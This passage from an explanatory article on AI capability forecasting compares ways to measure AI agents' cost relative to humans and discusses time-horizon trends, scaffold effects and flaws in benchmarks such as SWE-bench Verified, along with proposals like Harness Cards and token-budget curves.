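In March 2026 Redwood Research published a reply to Ord that examined costs model by model, using METR's public records of individual runs. It calculates a cost ratio, the AI's cost on a task divided by the human's. Most of the records give only a total token count, so the analysis assumes that half the tokens were input and half output, and averages the input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. A few tasks with exact costs suggested that this was a reasonable approximation.

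The first test takes each model's successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon. The median cost ratio for current frontier models is about 3%, with no upward trend across successive models. Using a narrower or wider range of task lengths gives the same result. At the 80% horizon, where models pass most tasks and selection matters less, the ratios are still well below 1 and show no upward trend, although o1-preview and o1 are noticeably more expensive.

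The second test compares short and long tasks. Among successful runs, the cost ratio falls as tasks get longer, whereas it would rise if models were extending their horizons through a few very expensive successes. Redwood Research doesn't interpret the fall as greater efficiency on long tasks, because models solve few of them and probably solve the cheap ones. But the horizon lengthens because of these successes, and they were not expensive for the length of the tasks.

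This evidence leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a model attempts ten two-hour tasks and solves five for $2 each. If the five failures cost $5 each, the total is $35, or $7 per solved task. If each failure runs to a $20 limit, the total is $110, or $22 per solved task, which is 11 times the cost of a typical success. Redwood Research also calculated the ratios with failures included. The ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on failed attempts, but changed little for most other models. They still showed no upward trend.

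### A cost-capped horizon

The third test bears most directly on the slope. It asks how long a model's horizon would be if a run counted as a success only when it solved the task for less than a set fraction of human cost. Redwood Research fitted one logistic curve to the chance that a model passes a task of a given length and another to the chance that a passing run is cheap enough. Multiplying them gives the chance of both:

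$$P(\text{pass and affordable}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{affordable} \mid \text{pass})$$

The cost-capped horizon is the longest task length at which this chance is at least 50%. For example, the human rate could be $100 an hour and the cap one tenth of human cost.

| Task length | Most the AI may spend | Chance of passing | Share of passing runs under the cap | Chance of passing under the cap |
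|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10 | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| 2 hours | $20 | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| 4 hours | $40 | 50% | 90% | 45% |

The model's horizon is four hours without the cap and two hours with it. The cap excludes only a tenth of the successes on four-hour tasks, but it halves the horizon because the chance of passing falls slowly as tasks get longer.

A year later, a new model has an ordinary horizon of 32 hours, so the horizon has doubled every four months. If the new model costs as much relative to humans as the old one did, its capped horizon is 16 hours, and the capped trend also doubles every four months. If the longer horizon came partly from spending more for each hour of human work, the cap excludes more of the new model's successes. Its capped horizon might then be only 8 hours, and the capped trend would double every six months. If Ord's hypothesis is right, the capped trend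 should therefore be slower than the uncapped one.

Redwood Research found that capping spending per task made almost no difference to the trend. Time horizons since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, the tightest cap allows $7.50 for a two-hour task. Over two years, doubling every 3.0 months gives 8 doublings and every 3.3 months gives 7.3, so the caps changed the measured growth by at most 0.7 doublings. For 80% horizons, the doubling times ranged from 2.8 to 3.1 months.

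The tightest caps also exclude some models entirely, so those trend lines are based on fewer points. METR's models were trying to solve the tasks, not to save money. They might have stayed under the caps more often if they had been told to work cheaply, so the capped horizons are probably too short. That would distort the slope only if newer models waste more or less money than older ones.

### Where the two analyses part

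Ord reports dollars per hour and Redwood Research reports a fraction of human cost, but the difference in units is not important. At a human cost of $120 an hour, a ratio of 3% is $3.60 an hour, and Ord's $13 an hour is a ratio of about 11%. They disagree because they measure the AI's cost differently, as the case of GPT-5 shows.

| | Ord | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A selection from one METR chart, up to GPT-5 | More models, including newer ones |
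| Cost of a task | The most that the tester allows for any one task | What successful runs actually used |
| Prices | o1's price standing in for o3's and GPT-5's | Each model's OpenRouter price, with a few substitutes |
| GPT-5 | $240 limit for a two-hour horizon | Median of $1.29 on successful tasks of one to two hours |
| What cost is compared with | Time horizon | Time horizon, and trends over successive models |

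The spending limit and the typical cost of a task differ because METR fits the time horizon to tasks of all lengths. Raising the limit from $10 mostly lets GPT-5 finish tasks that take humans four to 16 hours. Those extra successes move the fitted curve's 50% point from about two hours to about 3.5, although an ordinary two-hour task costs the same as before. Ord's method divides the cost of a long task by the length of a much shorter one. According to Redwood Research, this overstates the cost of a typical successful task by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could create a false trend or hide a real one.

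Ord defines hourly cost as the cost of a task right at the model's horizon, and Redwood Research's method measures that better. But the limit still matters, because someone who doesn't know in advance which tasks are cheap has to set it high enough for the expensive ones, and may spend all of it on a failure. The average cost per solved task is higher than the cost of the median success, and can match or exceed Ord's figure if the model keeps working on tasks it can't solve.

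The evidence on the slope favors Redwood Research. It analyzed more models, compared trends with and without a cap, and got similar results under several assumptions. Ord's upward trend relies heavily on o3 and GPT-5, which METR priced as if they were o1. If their real prices were a fifth of o1's, GPT-5 at two hours would cost $24 an hour by Ord's method, not $120. His token chart suggests that some correlation would remain, but tokens from different models are not equivalent, because large models use more computing per token than small ones.

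### How far cost records can be trusted

The price of a run depends on when and where someone buys it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens from Anthropic, but OpenRouter listed it at $6 and $30. If half the tokens are input, the average price is $9 per million from Anthropic and $18 from OpenRouter. But most of the tokens in a long run are input. If 95% were input, Anthropic's average price would be $3.60 per million, a fifth of the $18 estimate. An error of this size matters little for the trend if it applies equally to every model, but the share of input tokens differs between models that reason at length before each action and models that don't.

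Scaffolds also affect cost. If the model rereads its transcript every turn and the transcript grows by the same amount each time, a run with twice as many turns reads about four times as many tokens, unless the scaffold shortens the transcript. Higher costs on longer tasks can therefore come from a wasteful scaffold. Developers also set the default reasoning effort, and raising it makes a new model both better and more expensive. Cost data with one setting per model can't show how the new model would have scored with less effort, or an older model with more.

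Token prices also leave out other expenses. METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found that compute for the agents' experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thought its scaffold was probably inefficient. The software tasks behind the time horizon trend presumably need fewer experiments, but forecasts about AI research concern work where experiments are expensive.

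Despite these problems, cost records can put a rough limit on how much extra spending might add. Greenblatt guesses that in areas where answers are easy to check, eight times the compute might double the horizon once returns have diminished. The budget for a model that now costs 3% of human pay could then grow about 190-fold before reaching human cost, because human cost also rises as tasks get longer. The model's horizon would grow 5.8-fold, or 2.5 doublings, which is about eight months of progress at the recent rate. Redwood Research also argues that if companies decided to spend more, this would add to METR's trend, which hasn't depended on such increases so far.

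METR notes that leaving the budget unspecified matters less when an agent's performance levels off at a cost well below a human's, and more when the agent is still improving at that level of spending. METR's software tasks seem to fall into the first group, while AISI's cyber tests may be closer to the second. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, AISI's 2.5-million-token limit allows up to $12.50 of spending for a two-hour horizon, or about 5% of the $240 a human would be paid. The 50-million-token limit allows up to $250 for a 14-hour horizon, or about 15% of $1,680. These are limits, like Ord's, so typical runs cost less. But the maximum cost roughly tripled relative to human pay between the two limits, so part of the longer horizon in those tests came from spending more.

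## What a trend line should hold constant

A forecaster could hold the cost limit, the scaffold or the token budget constant, or hold nothing constant and take the best result from each date. Each choice gives a different trend line for the same models and suits a different question. An employer who wants to know when AI will cost less than staff needs a different line from a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do.

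### Four quantities to track

Some testers give every model the same scaffold, token budget and scoring rule. AISI measures its cyber time horizon this way, and CAIS does the same on SWE-bench Pro. The resulting trend line is useful for questions about the models themselves, such as whether the latest generation improved more than the one before. It is misleading when these conditions suit some generations better than others, or when the test becomes too easy for the models.

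Other forecasters want the best system available on each date, whatever its scaffold and budget. A trend line through these systems suits predictions of what people will be able to do with AI next year, because they will also have next year's scaffolds. METR comes close to measuring this by choosing a scaffold for each new model and giving it enough tokens for its performance to level off. But the line also rises when testers work harder on newer models, and it mixes lasting growth with one-time gains.

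A company deciding whether to publish a model's parameters needs to know the most anyone could ever make the model do, because it can't take the parameters back. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that safety testers should use the best available techniques and still treat the result as a lower bound. They suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. Anthropic's rules at the time, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. Estimates of a new model's full potential tend to be too low, because people have had less time to explore it.

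The relevant measure for employers and economists is the best performance achievable below a cost limit. Ord's argument about hourly costs supports using this measure, and Redwood Research estimates it with cost-capped horizons. The limit is hard to choose because prices fall, and a model that is too expensive at release may be affordable a year later. A limit based on wages is also a poor guide to what a government or a criminal group would pay.

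An invented example shows how far the four lines can diverge. Two models come out a year apart, and during that year better scaffolds double the older model's best time horizon from 20 to 40 minutes.

| Quantity | Older model | Newer model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaffold and budget | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 141 days |
| Best system on the release date | 20 minutes | 4 hours | 102 days |
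| Best result that anyone has found so far | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 141 days |
| Best result under a cost limit | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 122 days |

The third row is a proxy for each model's full potential, and it will change. If next year's scaffolds double the newer model's horizon to eight hours, the doubling time in that row will drop to 102 days.

### Whether better scaffolds count as progress

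Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called improvements of this kind "unhobbling" in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that models learn abilities in training that they can't use by default, and that fairly simple changes make those abilities usable. His examples include step-by-step reasoning, tools, scaffolds, longer memory and the extra training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. On METR's agent tasks, the basic version of GPT-4 scored 5%. The released version, which had this extra training, scored 20%, and by 2024 better training, tools and scaffolds had raised the score to nearly 40%.

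Aschenbrenner counts these gains as part of AI progress and argues that a forecast without them would predict a cleverer chatbot instead of an agent that works alone for weeks. Events have largely supported this view. In 2024 he wrote that models could manage only short exchanges, and by 2026 AISI was testing models that completed 12-hour cyber tasks.

However, he left unhobbling off his main chart. The chart shows training compute growing about threefold a year and better algorithms contributing another factor of about three, for roughly tenfold annual growth in what he calls effective compute. He thought unhobbling had contributed about as much as the growth in compute, but found it hard to express on the same scale.

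One of his forecasts illustrates both sides of the dispute. In 2024, he estimated that models could use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning coherently, and that learning to use millions would be a jump of four orders of magnitude. Using a trade-off between test-time and training compute from research on the board game Hex, he guessed that this might be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. Models have since learned to use millions of tokens, but they can make that jump only once. Growth beyond that is expensive. AISI estimates that work taking a human a week needs billions of tokens. At $5 per million, one billion tokens cost $5,000, slightly more than a week of an engineer's time at Ord's rate of $120 an hour.

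Davidson and colleagues suspect that some other techniques are also "one time gains". Majority voting, for example, is an obvious way to choose among many answers, and there may not be a much better one. Extending a trend that includes such a gain assumes that another of the same size will follow. Removing one doubling from METR's two-year trend lengthens its doubling time from 131 to about 160 days. Forecasts based on these two doubling times differ by a factor of two after two years and a factor of four after four years.

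The dispute is about whether new gains keep replacing the old ones. Aschenbrenner points out that individual improvements in image-recognition algorithms looked random, yet together they raised efficiency about threefold a year for nine years. Davidson and colleagues also expect further gains, since researchers had already improved on several early techniques, and larger models often benefited more from them. But they leave the rate of improvement over time to future research, and nobody has a comparable nine-year record for scaffolds. Recent evidence on coding scaffolds, where newer releases did little for a fixed model, suggests that those gains have slowed. A forecaster can reasonably keep past gains from scaffolds in the historical line, but needs separate evidence of continuing gains to extend them at the same rate.

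### Putting a scaffold on the scale of training compute

Davidson and colleagues offer a common unit for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to match the improvement from a technique. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40%, or 55% with a new scaffold. If a larger model of the same family would need compute C′ to score 55% without the scaffold, then

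$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Their example for agents is LATS, a scaffold that explores several solutions as branches of a tree, tests the code and continues from the most promising branch. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 did with an ordinary few-shot prompt. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so LATS had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10. By Aschenbrenner's figures, that is more than a year of growth in effective compute. However, LATS uses about 80 times the test-time compute of a single answer, because it tries five branches at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per branch.

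Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and because a large gain can mean only that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark. Their fitted estimate for Minerva's further training and majority voting on MATH is 1.2 million, and they regard some of their fitted figures as implausibly high. They also expect techniques to add less in combination than separately, so a forecaster can't multiply the gains of successive techniques.

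The ratio can be undefined for agents. A model that can't run code may never complete a task that requires running it, however much compute its developer uses for training, and then no value of C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two scaffolds instead of comparing a scaffold with a bare model, but they found little data for this. The unit therefore works best for techniques that improve answers to exam-style questions and worst for the shift from chatbots to agents, which changed scores the most.

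### A trend with a fixed token cap

AISI's cyber time horizon, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, is a good test of fixed conditions. AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens for each Cyber CTF task. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

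The cap understates what models can do, but AISI accepts this because it keeps results comparable over time and allows horizons to still be calculated. A tight budget therefore keeps a task set usable after it would otherwise have become too easy.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons on software tasks.

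Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Within the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Because the models almost never failed the longest tasks, AISI can't tell at what task length either model's success rate would start to fall, and the upper ends of its estimates are very uncertain. It also could not tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

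The 2.5-million-token cap kept the models comparable while the tasks remained hard enough. Their elicitation gaps still differed, since AISI later found the trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. For governments preparing for attacks, the larger budget is probably more relevant, because real attackers don't have to stop at 2.5 million tokens. In AISI's simulated network attacks, which allow up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had the same name but weaker results, so testers also have to record carefully which version of a model they used.

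### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) drew separate trend lines for simple and strong elicitation. For the simple line, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in one plain scaffold that had a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the strong line, they added the best scores from public leaderboards, where each team had used its own scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the plain scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

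Their method has two steps. A straight line predicts the rating z of a leading model from its release date x, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. An S-shaped curve then turns the rating into a benchmark score y:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

σ is the function that METR uses in its time horizon formula, and c, d, e and f are fitted numbers. Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 older models and six other benchmarks by fitting it to earlier models and predicting later ones. The method's typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from dates.

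The forecasts came out in February 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a best score so far of 80.9%. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) lists a best score of 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, the plain scaffold that the benchmark's developers use for every model. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in the same scaffold, according to Vals AI's archived leaderboard.

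| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% in February |
| Best scaffold, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% by late February |
| Simple scaffold reaches 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |
| Best scaffold reaches 90% | March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) | Between late February and September 2026 |

The forecast for the best scaffold was about 6 points too high, which is within the method's usual error, and the predicted date for 90% was close. The forecast for the simple scaffold was about 23 points too low. The scaffold may explain part of that miss, because mini-SWE-agent differs from the one Pimpale and colleagues used and probably allowed longer runs. They had also warned that their data came mostly from models without long reasoning, and that reasoning models might progress faster.

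They expected strong elicitation to be worth 33 points in January 2026, but it was worth about 4. Newer models can apparently do without an elaborate scaffold much of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed one to do. As a result, the line for simple scaffolds shows much more progress than the line for the best ones. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the best results of February 2026, the odds of solving a problem rose about 6.7-fold in simple scaffolds and 2.6-fold in the best ones, a twofold difference in progress on the logarithmic scale that METR uses.

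Flaws in the benchmark complicate the comparison. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many of the flawed problems' tests reject correct solutions. If those 82 problems were impossible to pass, no score could exceed about 84%, which may be why the best score rose only six points in the half year before February. A score of 97% on all 500 problems requires passing at least 67 of the 82. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the published fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Some of the later gains therefore probably come from models having seen the answers in training, which made the same tasks easier.

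On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 55% for simple elicitation and 66% for strong elicitation. They attribute the smaller gap to people having put less effort into Cybench scaffolds. So a trend line for the best system partly reflects how popular the benchmark is.

### Keeping scores comparable

The simplest remedy is to lock the scaffold, as CAIS does by running every model on SWE-bench Pro in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. But a locked scaffold can favor some models over others. In Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, while the companies' own figures put GPT-5.4 ahead, 57.7% to 53.4%. CAIS also found that OpenAI's models did better in Codex than in Terminus-2, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for the older GPT-5. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is therefore about 21 points larger in Terminus-2, so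 the locked scaffold makes progress between these two models look faster.

A locked scaffold gives a valid measure only of how well models work in that scaffold, but testers can run a second one as a check. CAIS did so, which is why the distortion is visible. A locked scaffold also goes out of date. The SWE-bench developers warn that scores from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because the first reads commands from the model's text and the second uses the model's tool-calling interface. Epoch AI started a new series after its own upgrade. Running a few models in both versions would connect the old series to the new one.

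No scaffold can fix a faulty benchmark. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so it isn't clear how much they affected the 57-point rise, or in which direction.

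Testing each model in each scaffold shows how much the choice of scaffold matters. According to Zhang and colleagues, the smallest valid design is two models in two scaffolds, with the same task order, scoring program, model settings and stopping rules. For a trend line, one model should be old and the other new. The useful figure is the new model's gain from the better scaffold minus the old model's gain. In CAIS's comparison, GPT-5.4 gained 4 points and GPT-5 gained 25, a difference of −21 points.

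The main objection to grids is their cost. On HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, one run of the 50 tasks cost between about $260 and $1,350 for models from 2025, without discounts for text that a model rereads. At those prices, a two-by-two grid with two runs per combination would cost between $2,100 and $10,800. But costs are falling. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at $1.29 per task in mini-SWE-agent, or about $65 for 50 tasks. Choosing the scaffolds is a harder problem, because one poor choice will produce a large effect in the grid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a standard measure of how different two scaffolds are.

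AISI recommends publishing each score as a curve over the token budget. Readers can then look up the score at the budget that matters to them, and forecasters can draw a separate trend line for each budget. A curve doesn't settle which budget to use when a chart needs one number, but publishing a single score only hides that choice. Cost is a more serious obstacle, since the curve has to extend far enough to level off. On MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. AISI is working on ways to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets, and on a minimum informative budget, beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve new tasks.

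Disclosure costs almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a Harness Card, a structured description of the scaffold under seven headings:

- Execution covers where the agent's code runs and the limits on steps and budget.
- Tool lists the tools and the error messages they return.
- Context describes what the model sees, what it remembers and how the scaffold shortens the record.
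- Scheduling sets out the main loop and the rules for retrying.
- Observability lists the records that the scaffold keeps.
- Verification describes any checks on the model's work.
- Governance covers permissions and human approval.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the scaffold is part of the product for someone buying an agent, but argue that it makes sense to separate the scaffold from the model when comparing models. They also concede that disclosure may not stop a company from choosing whichever scaffold makes its model look best. But a forecaster with cards for a whole series could see where the conditions changed and treat the scores before and after separately. This is often impossible now because most of the sources McFadyen and colleagues reviewed gave no token budget.

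Every other remedy works better if old models stay available. A card can record that GPT-4 ran with a small budget in a simple scaffold, but testers need a new run to measure how much that mattered. Companies can fairly object that keeping an old model in service ties up computers that could run a better one. But testers need only occasional access for a few weeks, for instance when a major benchmark changes its scaffold. A company could load the stored parameters for that. An old model may still do badly in a scaffold designed for its successors, so testers would also have to try it in an old one.
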